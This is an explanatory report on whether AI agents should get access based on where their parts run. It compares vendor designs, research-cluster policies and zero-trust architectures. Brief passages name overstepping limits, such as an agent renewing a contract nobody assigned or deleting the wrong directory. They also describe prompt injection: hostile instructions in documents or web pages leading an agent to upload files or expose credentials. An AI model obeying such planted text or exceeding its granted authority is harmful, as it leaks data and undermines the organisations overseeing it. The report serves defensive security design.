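# Where an AI Agent Runs as a Basis for Granting It Access

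## The parts of an agent and where each can run

An AI agent combines an AI model with software that lets the model take actions, such as running commands or changing records. An agent connected to a database can run a query that a chatbot could only explain. Any organisation that uses agents has to decide what each one may access, and organisations often base this decision at least partly on where the agent runs. For example, they might let an agent on an employee's computer open internal files but refuse the same files to an agent in a software vendor's cloud. This is a location rule, meaning an access rule that depends on where some part of an agent runs.

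Instead of basing access on location, an organisation can check every request regardless of where it comes from, require technical proof of what software is running, or decide based on which model drives the agent. Comparing these options with location rules requires care about what counts as "the agent", because an agent is seldom one program on one machine.

### Six parts

Six parts of an agent matter for access: the user interface, the harness, model inference, tool execution, the credential store and the session record. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post about a service that runs agents for customers, uses three components: session, harness and sandbox. A finer division helps with access because each of the six parts can sit on a different machine under a different operator, and each lets its operator see, change and stop different things.

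The user interface is the window, web page or command line where a person types a request and reads the reply. Its operator can see both and could alter either before it arrives. People often approve risky steps there too, so the operator also controls what they read before approving. A user can press a stop button, but the interface is a less reliable place to stop an agent than it looks. If the other parts run elsewhere, closing the laptop may close only the interface while the task continues.

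The harness is the program that runs the agent's loop. It gathers the text the model will read (the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools, earlier results) and sends it to the model. If the model's output contains a request for an action, the harness passes the request to a tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches some limit. The operator of the harness sees almost everything that happens in a task and can rewrite the instructions, trim what the model reads, withhold a tool, refuse individual actions or end the loop.

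Model inference is the computation that turns this text into the model's next output. The model only produces text, and other software acts on it by, for example, opening files or sending messages. The company that runs inference sees everything the harness submits, including whatever a tool has just read from a file or database. The company can also replace the model with another version or decline to serve a request. It learns about the effects of an action only from the results the harness sends back.

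Tool execution is the part where an action takes effect, on the machine that runs the command or queries the database. The machine's operator sees the actual command and data, sets the permissions under which the command runs, and controls egress, the outbound network traffic by which data can leave. The operator can stop an action by killing the process or cutting the connection, whatever the model and harness are doing. The harness may have very little information about this machine. In Anthropic's design, the harness sends a tool's name and an input and gets back a string. Anthropic's engineers write that what receives the call could be "a container, a phone, or a Pokémon emulator". Some customers run this part on their own equipment. Anthropic's *Security model* states that the company does not inspect these customers' software and could not detect a compromise in it.

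The credential store holds the passwords, keys and access tokens that open other systems. Its operator can cut an agent off by replacing a credential, withdrawing it or refusing to hand it out. The store can run apart from the code that depends on it. Anthropic keeps customers' tokens in a vault, and a proxy (a separate relay program) fetches the right one when a tool call goes out, so the harness never handles it. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* says that the company can also renew expiring tokens for customers, and that customers who run tool execution themselves can set up their own proxy to insert the secret as the request leaves. OpenAI has a similar vault, which ties each credential to the address of one tool server (a program that offers an agent actions or data).

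The session record is the history of the task. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes it as a log of every model call, tool call and result, complete enough for someone to reconstruct the whole run. The record's operator can later read what the model read, including any data that a tool returned. On Anthropic's service, the record stays on the company's servers until the customer deletes it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*. Because the record sits outside the harness, a new harness can resume from the last entry after a crash, so killing one harness process may not end the task.

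### Deployment types and isolation

Companies rarely describe their agents part by part. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, uses broader labels. An enterprise-managed agent runs on infrastructure the customer controls. The customer manages the running agent, its credentials and its access controls, while the model provider supplies inference and processes the data the customer sends. With a platform-managed agent, the provider operates the platform and the harness. The provider then tends to take on responsibility for the infrastructure and for keeping customers isolated from one another, but the customer still decides who may invoke the agent, what it may reach and which actions need approval.

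A locally managed harness runs on a device or server the enterprise controls. It may run commands and read files there while the model runs elsewhere, in which case prompts, file contents and tool results can reach the model provider. A remote harness runs outside the user's device, and either the enterprise or a provider may operate it. In a hybrid arrangement, a remote harness directs tools or connectors that stay inside the enterprise's infrastructure. OpenAI adds that the customer remains responsible for managing such a connector even though a remote agent initiates the request.

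These labels overlap. A harness on a server in a company's own data centre is locally managed, because the company controls the server, and also remote, because it runs outside the user's device. The overlap does no harm in a guide about dividing up responsibility, but if an access rule gave "local" agents more access than "remote" ones, two administrators could reach opposite results from the same rule.

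OpenAI says twice in the guide that a harness provides no isolation by itself. The harness coordinates the work and may add restrictions, such as asking the user before it deletes a file. But the firm limits on what a command can touch come from the environment where it runs and the systems it tries to reach. A coding agent running under an employee's ordinary account has that employee's ambient authority, the power a program has because of the account or machine it runs on. Without further controls, its commands can open any file the employee can open. Narrowing that access requires running the commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent's code can touch, and restricting egress.

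Moving the harness to a cloud does not provide isolation either. The first version of Anthropic's hosted service kept the session, the harness and the sandbox together in one container, a packaged environment for running software. Code the model wrote ran next to the credentials, so a hostile instruction in something the model read could lead it to expose them. The engineers moved the harness out of the container and put the credentials beyond the sandbox's reach. They thought the obvious remedy, narrowing the credentials' permissions, assumed limits on what an increasingly capable model could do with restricted credentials. Both versions ran in a vendor's cloud, and a tight sandbox on a laptop would have separated code from credentials better than the first version did.

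### Access control

Most of the existing vocabulary of access control also applies to agents. A principal is a person, program or machine to which a system can grant access. Authentication establishes which principal is making a request, and authorization determines what that principal may do. Systems often authenticate a principal but deny its request. For example, a payroll system may verify an employee's identity at login but not let them see a colleague's salary.

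OpenAI wants companies to treat an agent as a non-human principal with an identity distinct from the employee's, and to establish for each request who is acting and on whose behalf. It also distinguishes being able to do something from being authorized to do it. Its example is an agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The vendor and the amount may fall within the agent's limits, but renewing would commit the company to a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task.

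Systems commonly grant access through an access token, a short string that an authorization server issues and that lets its holder make certain requests. A token usually has an expiry time and a scope, such as permission to read files but not to write them. It should also have an audience, which is the only service that should accept it. A hospital's pharmacy database should reject a token issued for the hospital's scheduling system, even if both rely on the same authorization server. Checking the audience limits the damage when a token leaks and prevents a dishonest service from using a token it receives to access other services.

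OpenAI advises using short-lived tokens with narrow scopes. Even with these tokens, stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. Ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. Different operators can run the harness and the credential store, so an organisation may be able to stop the agent or revoke its access, but not both.

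### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most common open protocol between agents and tool servers. When the protocol's current version came out in July, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits.

MCP has three roles. The host is the application that connects to the model, enforces consent and security policy, and keeps the full conversation. It creates clients, each of which connects to exactly one server, and the servers offer tools or data. The design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) state that a server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. In MCP, "host" means a program, roughly the harness together with any interface attached to it, although elsewhere in computing the word often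 means a machine. An MCP host can run on a laptop or in a data centre.

A server can be a local process or a remote service. With a stdio (standard input and output) connection, the client launches the server as a subprocess and the two exchange lines of text. According to Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client can also shut the server down by closing its input, then by force if the server keeps running. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says such a server should take its credentials from its environment, which in practice means whatever the user's machine and account already provide. This is another case of ambient authority, which the protocol relies on here.

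The other connection uses HTTP, the protocol of the web. The server runs as an independent process and can handle many clients at once, so a client can cancel its own request but has no subprocess to kill. HTTP servers are usually remote, but they can also run on the user's own machine. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) provides for such local servers and recommends that they accept connections only from that machine.

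MCP's authorization procedure for HTTP connections uses OAuth, a common standard for letting one program act for a user at another. The client sends a request without a token, and the tool server refuses it and indicates where to find an authorization server. The client then opens a browser window at the authorization server and specifies which tool server it needs to access. Once the user approves, the authorization server issues a token for that tool server, and the client attaches the token to every later request. The tool server must check that the token was issued for it, and it must not accept or pass on any other token. None of these steps establishes where the client runs.

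The whole procedure is optional, partly for historical reasons. Jaiswal (2026) recounts in *MCP 2026-07-28* that the protocol began as a way for one desktop application to talk to a local server, and that many early servers ran with no authorization at all. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, analysed 6,137 MCP servers and still found insecure authorization in 46.4% of them, meaning that the server either made no check or made one check and reused the result for later callers. A missing check matters less on a machine with one user and one client than on a shared machine, but a survey of code cannot show where each server's owner will run it.

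The July 2026 version also removed sessions. Each request now carries what a server needs to process it, so a Model Context Protocol server can run as multiple identical copies behind a load balancer, which spreads requests across machines. Two consecutive calls to one tool server may reach different computers, possibly in different places.

### A hospital analyst's request

Suppose an analyst at a hospital asks an agent to summarise a restricted table of patient records. The interface is on the analyst's laptop. The harness, the model and the session record are in a vendor's cloud, and tool execution and the credentials are inside the hospital's network. Vendors already sell agents with much the same split, including Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* and a product from the coding-tool company Cursor. The example assumes a contract that lets the vendor hold patient data, which a hospital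 cannot take for granted. For its hosted agents, Anthropic does not currently offer the agreement that HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, requires, because the service keeps session histories on Anthropic's servers.

The laptop sends the analyst's request to the vendor's cloud, where the harness logs it and sends it to the model. The model outputs a request to query the patient table. The harness uses an MCP client to send that request to a tool server inside the hospital network. The tool server takes the database credential from the hospital's store, runs the query and returns the rows to the harness. The harness adds the rows to the session record and sends them to the model, which writes the summary, and the laptop displays it.

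| Part | Where it runs | What the operator there can see, change or stop |
|---|---|---|
| User interface | Analyst's laptop | Sees the request and the summary; can interrupt the task |
| Harness | Vendor's cloud | Sees each tool request and the rows that come back; can refuse a request or end the loop |
| Model inference | Vendor's cloud | Sees the rows as part of the submitted text; can change the model or decline to serve it |
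| Tool execution | Hospital network | Sees the query; can limit the rows it returns or cut the connection |
| Credential store | Hospital network | Can replace or revoke the database credential |
| Session record | Vendor's cloud | Holds a copy of the rows until someone deletes it |

Three of the six parts are in the vendor's cloud, two are in the hospital's network and one is on a laptop, so the agent has no single location. A database administrator who looks at the logs finds a query from a machine inside the hospital. In MCP systems, as Huang and colleagues observe, the database or other back-end system identifies only the tool server, not the agent behind it. The hospital's privacy officer, looking at the same task, finds patient rows on a vendor's servers. Both are right, because the database credential stayed in the hospital while the patient data was sent to the vendor.

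If the hospital becomes worried partway through, it can revoke the credential or shut down the tool server, and the agent won't be able to read any more of the table. The rows it has already read stay in the vendor's session record, and the model can keep using them until someone ends the loop.

The hospital might well write a rule that only agents inside its network may read the patient table. This agent qualifies if the rule refers to where tools execute, but not if it refers to where the harness or the model runs. Even a rule that named the part would not account for what data the tool server returns. If the server returned counts and averages instead of individual rows, far less information about patients would reach the vendor, even though all six parts would still run in the same places.

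## The case for deciding access by location

The case for location rules is that if an organisation makes agents run on machines it controls, some of its protection no longer depends on predicting what a model will do. Whoever runs a machine controls its outbound network traffic, its logs, the credentials on it and its off switch, and all four controls keep working when the model makes a mistake or obeys an attacker. The hospital in the example above can be sure that its own database will reject a password it has revoked, even though it cannot be sure what the vendor's model will do if a patient's notes contain a hostile instruction.

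### Controls that hold whatever the model does

OpenAI holds that harnesses guide an agent but put no hard limit on what it can do. The chipmaker NVIDIA takes the same view of prompts and a model's own safeguards, which it calls behavioural controls to distinguish them from infrastructure controls such as firewalls and sandboxes.

Some evidence comes from NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that over six months of testing agents, the team kept finding the same four failures: missing access control, tools that could run arbitrary code, unrestricted outbound network access, and secrets stored in plain text. Attackers also routinely get past guardrails written into prompts and second models assigned to judge the first. These findings concern deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often guardrails fail in ordinary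 use. But the machine's operator can fix all four failures without changing the model.

An agent may read a web page that contains instructions to upload a customer file to an unfamiliar server, and it may well follow them. If the machine's firewall allows only listed destinations, the upload still fails. With a credential proxy like Anthropic's, the agent has no password to reveal. A log on another system records the attempt even if the agent omits it from its own report, and the operator can shut the machine down without the agent's cooperation. In NVIDIA's *Reference Architecture*, neither the user nor the agent can request a new destination during a task, so someone on the platform team has to add it to the list.

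Even with these controls, the agent could send the customer file to a destination on the list, such as a shared code repository. If the model runs elsewhere, the list also has to include the company that runs it.

Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) applies the same reasoning to OpenClaw, an agent program that people install on their own machines and that can download and run extensions. OpenClaw inherits "the trust (and risk) of the machine" where it runs. Microsoft therefore considers it unfit for a standard workstation and would allow it only on a separate computer or a dedicated virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), with its own accounts and no sensitive data. The company expects any agent that browses the web and installs extensions to encounter malicious input eventually, and restricting where the agent runs limits what it can damage when that happens.

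Restricting what an agent can reach from its location can also allow it more freedom there. Stripe's *Minions* describes how the payments company merges over 1,300 code changes a week, all written by unattended agents and reviewed by people. Each agent runs on a "devbox", a standardised cloud machine that is ready within ten seconds and easy to replace. Devboxes cannot reach real customer data, production services or arbitrary internet addresses, so Stripe gives the agents full permissions there and skips confirmation prompts. Its engineers found it hard to give an agent on a laptop full use of a developer's shell and still constrain it properly.

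The company had already built devboxes for its human engineers, so the arrangement was easy to adopt. The agents can call MCP tools that reach beyond the devbox, so a separate control system stops them from using those tools destructively.

Vendors apply the argument from operator control to their own machines. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a contract to supply models for classified US military work. The company agreed to deploy its models only in the cloud, not on edge devices (hardware in the field). This lets OpenAI keep running and updating classifiers, programs that check for forbidden uses such as mass domestic surveillance. The rule here limits the customer's conduct. The argument favours whichever machines the rule's author controls, so a vendor and a customer can both accept it and each want the model on their own machines.

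### NVIDIA's managed workspace

NVIDIA's *Always-on, Autonomous Agents, Now Safe for the AI Factory* introduces Secure Agent Workspace, a reference design for companies whose employees want agents that work for hours without supervision. The company sets up a virtual machine for each employee to run the agent, and the employee uses the laptop only to access it. The company can then enforce its controls on the virtual machine "irrespective of how the agent is prompted". NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* allows approved unattended agents to run in the workspace but not on the local laptop.

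The workspace can be outside the company's premises. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* gives instructions for a company's own data centre and for Microsoft's Azure cloud, so "location" in this rule means a boundary the company manages. The rule restricts where the harness and tools run, but the model can run on a nearby graphics processor or at a hosted service, so data could still reach an outside model's operator.

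The design has three layers of security. The first controls what enters and leaves. Employees log in through the company's single sign-on and one access broker, the network blocks every destination not on an approved list, a person reviews changes to systems of record, and a log captures each session. The second is a runtime sandbox inside the virtual machine, which limits the files, processes and addresses the agent can use, while a proxy holds its credentials. The third is signed policy. A central team writes the sandbox's rules and signs them cryptographically, and the runtime verifies them on every call, so neither the agent nor its user can loosen them without being noticed.

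Customers can deploy the first layer today, as Phase I, and Phase II adds the other two. NVIDIA maintains that removing any one layer leaves the others insufficient, so by its own standard, Phase I alone is not enough.

The company's threat model describes which protections would still work as an attacker took over more of the system. "Root" here means full administrative control of the virtual machine's operating system, and the hypervisor is the software that runs the virtual machines.

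| What the attacker controls | What still holds in Phase I | What Phase II adds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, for example through a hostile instruction in a document | Network allowlist, human review of writes, audit log | Sandbox that blocks unlisted traffic, credential proxy, policy check on every call |
| A program inside the agent's process, without administrative rights | Limits on processes, network allowlist | Tighter limits on processes and system calls; the proxy still holds the secrets |
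| Root on the workspace's operating system | Detection of unusual traffic, kill switch, rebuild from a clean image, revocation of the user's login, comparison of logs across machines | Protection against tampering with the policy; secrets stay safe if the proxy is out of root's reach; logs continue from outside |
| The hypervisor or the system that manages it | Nothing in this design; the infrastructure provider's own controls apply | The same |

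The table supports the argument from operator control, with conditions. An attacker who takes over the agent still faces a firewall and a human reviewer. An attacker with root has defeated most of the defenses inside the virtual machine, and in Phase I the company can mainly detect the intrusion, shut the machine down and rebuild it. The firewall should still work because the design puts it outside the virtual machine, although the threat model lists only traffic detection against such an attacker. In Phase II, the secrets stay protected only if the company hosts the credential proxy where an attacker with root cannot reach it.

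In the last row, the attacker is the operator, and a location rule cannot protect against whoever runs the location. NVIDIA suggests hardware attestation as an optional extra for customers who do not trust their host.

### Rules on shared research clusters

Research computing centres publish some of the most specific location rules. Their clusters are groups of powerful computers that many scientists share. Users log in to a few login nodes and submit heavy work to a scheduler, which runs it on compute nodes.

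Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, bars AI editor extensions such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code when a researcher's editor is connected to its cluster through Remote-SSH. This feature shows the cluster's files in an editor on the researcher's laptop. The editor also starts a second program on the cluster, the extension host, and the AI extension runs inside it. From there the extension may open connections to outside AI services. A researcher could easily think of this as an agent on a laptop, so it helps that the rule specifies which part it covers.

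The centre's broader rule covers any AI tool on the cluster that "phones home", whether to send prompts, data or usage statistics, check for updates automatically, or sync in the background. Researchers may not call public AI services from the cluster, even with test data, unless they have a documented exception. They may run offline models if the weights, code and tools are all on internal storage and outbound access is disabled. They may also use an AI tool to write code and run that code on the cluster after reviewing it, provided it has no connection to the AI service. Fred Hutch separately bans DeepSeek's models regardless of where they run.

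The University of Utah's computing centre (CHPC) divides its machines into a General Environment and a Protected Environment for sensitive data. CHPC's *Coding Agents* allows approved outside AI tools only in the General Environment. The centre also hosts its own open-source model, which a coding agent called OpenCode uses by default, so prompts should go only to a server the centre runs. The centre still tells researchers not to use OpenCode in the Protected Environment, because the model's server is in the General Environment. It plans to offer the service in the Protected Environment when new hardware arrives.

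This rule depends on which controls surround each machine, not on who the operator is, because the same staff run both environments. The centre is also still checking whether OpenCode sends data elsewhere in the background.

The University of Southern California made nearly the opposite choice to Fred Hutch. According to USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* (July 2026), researchers can use Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, on its two clusters, while the models run in the providers' clouds. USC CARC warns that sensitive data could reach those providers, but the harm it mostly describes is an agent deleting the wrong directory or slowing a login node for hundreds of people.

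To prevent this, the centre installs three safeguards on the machines. The model reads a text file that describes how the cluster works and which files to avoid. Fixed permission rules deny some actions, such as reading a user's private login keys, and require confirmation for others. Root, the administrator's account, owns the rule files, so users cannot loosen the rules in the supported program.

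The third safeguard is a script that checks each proposed command or file action and blocks it, allows it or prompts the user. It records every decision in an audit log. The script can stop a destructive command on another group's project directory even when the cluster's file permissions would allow it. Staff tested the script on hundreds of made-up requests without executing them, then tried the agents in more than sixty real scenarios and adjusted the rules.

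MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) prefers to keep agents off its shared machines. Its *Agentic Coding Best Practices* calls the laptop the right place for the agent "in almost every case". The next choices, in order, are the researcher's own workstation, servers belonging to their research group, and a compute node reserved through the scheduler. A script kills any agent it finds on the nodes reserved for submitting jobs.

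The laboratory worries about agents that search enormous directory trees and slow the shared file system for everyone. It also worries about agents that keep retrying a failed login. The first lockout lasts two minutes, and each further one lasts twice as long. Lockouts apply to the network address, so one agent can lock out colleagues who share that address.

### Rules about where data may go

Some location rules come from the terms for using data. PhysioNet distributes medical research datasets, including MIMIC, a widely used collection of de-identified hospital records. Researchers who want restricted data agree not to share access to it with anyone else. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) applies this to AI, prohibiting researchers from sharing access with third parties, including through an API (an interface that lets one program call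 another) or an online platform. PhysioNet strongly recommends models that researchers run locally.

The notice then sets conditions for cloud services anyway. The service must not retain the data, train on it or let people review it, and a researcher who cannot fully verify this should not use the service. These conditions seem to conflict with the flat prohibition, unless PhysioNet does not count temporary processing as sharing. The notice also warns that internal logging or caching may undermine a promise of zero retention. A hosted agent that keeps its session record on the vendor's servers, as Anthropic's does, would fail the retention condition.

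PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) recommended several services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, provided researchers opted out of human review. In its current notice, PhysioNet endorses none and says it cannot verify what outside services do with data. With a local model, nobody has to verify a vendor's practices.

Banks, insurers and airlines face a similar problem with records on mainframes, the large computers that handle much of their daily business. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What agents look like when the data can't leave the building* (September 2026), Gil Peleg argues for moving the reasoning to the data. Companies usually give a cloud model access by extracting records, indexing them and putting the relevant parts in a prompt, and every stage creates another copy to protect. Peleg would instead give the model a task, a list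 of tools and a description of how the data is organised. A harness inside the company's security perimeter then reads and analyses the records, and returns only results that the person asking is entitled to see.

The mainframe helps to enforce this. On many systems, an agent that lacks the right tool can improvise with shell commands, but a shell can't reach most mainframe records, so engineers must build and authorise each capability separately. Peleg also describes running each request under the identity of the person who made it, so that the mainframe's existing permissions determine which accounts the agent can read. A general-purpose gateway for agents may not be able to work this out. Because the program that asserts these identities could run work as any user, Peleg wants it to be small, with a fixed list of operations.

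Reading live records avoids stale copies, but it takes time and can compete with the company's ordinary transactions at busy periods. Peleg also acknowledges that financial and privacy regulations generally don't require data to be kept in a particular place. Many companies chose to keep production data in their own environment, sometimes because they had promised clients they would. Some information still leaves that environment. For example, a list of transfers that look fraudulent may reveal much of what made the underlying records sensitive.

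### Different harms, different rankings

| Rule | Part whose location it names | Harm it targets | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fred Hutch | Harness (as an editor extension) and inference | Data leaving the cluster | Offline models on the cluster; reviewed code with no link to an AI service |
| University of Utah CHPC | Harness and inference | Exposure of sensitive data | Approved agents in the General Environment |
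| USC CARC | Harness and tool execution | Damage to shared files, overloaded login nodes | Claude Code and Codex on the cluster, with models in the cloud |
| MIT CSAIL | Harness | Overloaded shared machines, lockouts | Agents on laptops, workstations, group servers and reserved compute nodes |
| NVIDIA | Harness and tool execution | Accidental writes, hostile instructions, takeover of the machine | Unattended agents in a managed workspace, with a local or hosted model |
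| Microsoft | Harness and tool execution | Stolen credentials, malicious extensions | OpenClaw on an isolated machine |
| PhysioNet | Inference | Disclosure of records to third parties | Local models; cloud services that meet its conditions |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Harness and tool execution | Copies of records outside the company | A cloud model that receives only limited results |
| OpenAI | Inference | Misuse by the customer | Use through the cloud, with the vendor's checks running |

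These organisations would rank the safety of a laptop, a shared cluster and a vendor's cloud differently. MIT CSAIL prefers the laptop, which is the only place where NVIDIA rules out unattended agents. Both positions are reasonable, because an agent that indexes everything it finds on a laptop mostly slows down its owner, but it may also be able to reach the owner's files and passwords. MIT CSAIL handles disclosure with a separate rule that only MIT's own AI platform may receive data the university classes as medium risk.

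Fred Hutch and USC CARC have different location rules for almost the same software in almost the same place, and each rule does little about the harm that most worries the other centre. USC CARC's script might stop an agent from deleting a colleague's data, but the contents of the files the agent reads still go to a provider. Fred Hutch's rule prevents that disclosure, but an offline model connected to the right tools could still delete a directory.

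A rule can also move one part of an agent and leave the dangerous part where it was. Purdue RCAC's *Using AI Agents on Gilbreth* recommends running the harness on the researcher's own machine and connecting remotely to the university's Gilbreth cluster. This keeps the harness off the login nodes, but its commands still run on the cluster with all the researcher's permissions, so a mistaken deletion does the same damage as before.

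### Arizona's approval rule

The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* covers a similar research system, but its rules depend mainly on whether a person approves each action. The university prohibits any workflow in which an AI system acts repeatedly, without approval for each action, until it reaches a goal. One of its examples is an agent that changes code, runs it, evaluates the result and tries again, though coding agents are useful largely because they can do this. Safeguards that exist only in a prompt do not count as human oversight. Researchers may run open-source language models on compute nodes, but the agent rules apply as soon as a model can execute commands. Location matters mostly on login nodes, where the university forbids heavy agent work.

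Fred Hutch bans outbound connections, while the University of Arizona requires human approval, so an agent can satisfy one rule and break the other. An agent that uses an offline model and renames files on the cluster all night without approval complies with Fred Hutch's ban, but Arizona would prohibit it. If a researcher approves every command from an agent whose model is in the cloud, the agent meets Arizona's requirement but breaks Fred Hutch's rule.

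Human approval can catch a harmful command in a permitted location, which a location rule alone cannot, but it relies on people paying attention. NERSC, a US national supercomputing centre, warns of approval fatigue, in which users who have to approve too many routine actions stop treating the requests as warnings. It recommends letting agents edit freely inside one working directory and stopping them when they try to go outside it. Stripe removed the prompts and relied on the devbox. That would not help a researcher whose agent needs to change valuable shared data, because a disposable machine protects only what the agent cannot reach from inside it.

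Arizona's administrators also cannot see from the cluster whether a person read a command before approving it, so the policy lets them terminate activity that looks like an improperly supervised agent, even before they know what the user intended.

### An enforceable proxy

An obvious objection to all these rules is that the hospital wants to prevent leaks of patient data and wrong changes to records, and the harness's location is only a proxy for those risks. Location rules can therefore be too strict or too lenient. Utah's rule excludes a model that the university's own staff run, and Fred Hutch's excludes a test file with nothing sensitive in it. An agent in an approved location, however, can misuse anything it has permission to access. Advocates of zero trust, which means checking every request wherever it comes from, conclude that organisations should examine the request itself.

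Defenders of location rules can reply that administrators have to work with what they can observe and control. Administrators can block connections from a cluster to outside AI services, keep a dataset off a machine, or kill agents on a login node. They cannot inspect a model's intentions, and they may be unable to tell a test file from a patient's record inside an encrypted connection. The controls they do have are crude, but they work even on users who have never read the policy. If a hospital wants to keep patient records from reaching an outside model, blocking the connection is more dependable than asking every agent not to use it.

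This reply is persuasive only where the operator enforces the rule. USC CARC acknowledges that researchers can install their own copy of an agent and bypass its settings, and that a hard boundary would also need network and credential controls. Purdue once published similar settings and described them as enforced across its clusters, but withdrew them after testing. Purdue RCAC's *Harness Settings (Retired)* explains that users install and configure their own harnesses, which a system-wide file does not reliably control. Running on the cluster therefore did not bring those agents under the administrators' control. The centre now gives agents information about each cluster and leaves permissions to the user.

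An administrator who writes a location rule therefore needs to know what limits an agent in each place. NERSC suggests running agents with full permissions only in an isolated container, with network access disabled and shared data mounted read-only. On Purdue's Gilbreth cluster, containers automatically get write access to users' home, project and scratch directories, and Purdue RCAC warns that they are not a sandbox. A rule that allowed unattended agents "only in containers" would protect files at NERSC but not on Gilbreth.

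## The case for ignoring location and checking every request

Advocates of zero trust would not give an agent access merely because it runs in a container, on a company laptop or inside a data centre. They would treat requests the same way wherever they came from. The idea is older than AI agents and arose from problems with treating everything inside a corporate network as trusted.

### BeyondCorp and NIST

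Companies traditionally put a firewall at the edge of their network and gave the computers behind it fairly free access to internal systems. *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) compares this to a medieval castle, where anyone who gets past the drawbridge can reach everything inside. According to the paper, Google, where Ward and Beyer worked, began replacing this model after Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack in 2009.

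Ward and Beyer give two reasons for the change. An intruder who breached the perimeter could easily move around the internal network. The perimeter was also getting harder to define, because employees worked on phones and from hotels and the company's applications were moving to the cloud. Google concluded that it should treat its internal network as no safer than the public internet.

Suppose a Google engineer in a café opens the company's code-review tool. The request goes to a proxy on the public internet. The laptop presents a certificate that matches its entry in an inventory of company devices, and the engineer signs in with a password and a second factor. An access control engine then confirms that this person is an engineer, that the laptop is in good standing and that both have a high enough trust level. It repeats these checks on every request. In a Google office, the same laptop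 joins a network with almost no special privileges, and its requests go through the same proxy.

Google's BeyondCorp grants access only to devices that Google manages, regardless of which network they are on. A company laptop can get in from a café, but a personal laptop at headquarters cannot. Applied to agents, "managed devices only" is a location rule, because it restricts where the agent's harness can run.

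The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turned the approach into general guidance in *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which describes the same weakness in government networks. Agencies had strong internet gateways, but a user or intruder who got inside could reach many systems. Unauthorised "lateral movement" from one internal system to another had become one of the agencies' biggest problems. The gateways also did not protect remote workers or cloud services.

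Under the seven tenets of NIST's guidance, an organisation should treat every data source and computing service as a resource to protect. It should secure all communication wherever it originates, and hold requests from its own network to the same requirements as any others. It should grant access one session at a time, with only the privileges the task needs, under a policy that adapts to current conditions. It should also monitor the state of its devices, enforce authentication and authorization before every access, and use what it learns to improve the policy.

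In NIST's design, a policy engine decides whether to grant each request, and an enforcement point opens or closes the connection. Everything beyond the enforcement point is an "implicit trust zone", like the departure area of an airport, where passengers who have cleared security mix freely. The organisation should place the enforcement point as close to each resource as possible to keep this zone small.

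The evidence in both documents comes from experience of how intrusions spread, and neither document compares breaches before and after the change. That experience is still good evidence that a position inside a network does not make a request trustworthy. It provides much less evidence about whether an organisation gains anything by controlling the machine that makes the request, though both designs are based on the assumption that it does.

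NIST's tenets already cover agents, because Rose and colleagues define the "subjects" that request access to include applications and other non-human entities. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reads the word more narrowly, as only users and devices. But it usefully concludes from the tenet on sessions that an agent should need authorization for each action within a session tied to one task, and should hold no standing grant. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) points out that an agent hijacked by hostile text is still correctly authenticated, so a system that verifies only identity and context will let it through.

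### Google's Beyond Zero

BeyondCorp mostly controls access to whole applications, although it can treat parts of an application differently. This worked tolerably when the user was a person who opened a few documents an hour. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) proposes a separate decision for each action on each resource, whether the request comes through a web page, an API or MCP. An agent allowed to use the company's document store would still need permission to read a particular document in it.

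The design starts with what Valente and Zalewski call the floor, a set of static rules that always apply. Above it, an AI reasoning engine considers the person's job and current assignments, the sensitivity of the data and recent behaviour. It can allow the action, deny it or issue a challenge, such as asking the user to touch a security key or get a manager's approval. If the risk looks serious, the system can "contain" a user by withdrawing some or all of their access.

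Having a model reason through every request would slow everyone down, so much of the reasoning happens in advance. AI reads staff records, project assignments and documents, and converts them into simple attributes, such as "works on customers A, B and C" or "highly confidential". When a request arrives, a fast check looks up these attributes. A slower analysis examines a longer stretch of activity and can intervene after the first risky action.

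In Valente and Zalewski's example, SalesGenie, an internal agent with permission to read sales reports, tries to open a confidential strategy document. BeyondCorp would allow this because the agent and the person who prompted it both have valid credentials and an authorised machine. A Beyond Zero policy requires a matching work assignment for anything highly confidential, and this person handles only financial-services accounts in the US Northeast. The person must therefore confirm that they intended the request, then get approval from the team that owns the document. If they fail these challenges and the slower analysis finds signs of data theft, the system contains them.

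InfoQ's *Beyond Zero*, a news report on the paper's reception, describes one commenter's objection that AI should not control access because it is non-deterministic. The example partly answers this. An ordinary rule stops SalesGenie, and the AI mainly supplies the attributes that the rule uses, so the same attributes produce the same decision. But if the AI has labelled the strategy document as routine, the rule will let SalesGenie read it every time. The objection applies more strongly to containment, which Valente and Zalewski expect the system to carry out without human review in the vast majority of cases. *Agentic-ZTA* (2026), which proposes that AI agents enforce zero-trust policy, still leaves open as a research question whether their decisions would be accurate, accountable and fast enough.

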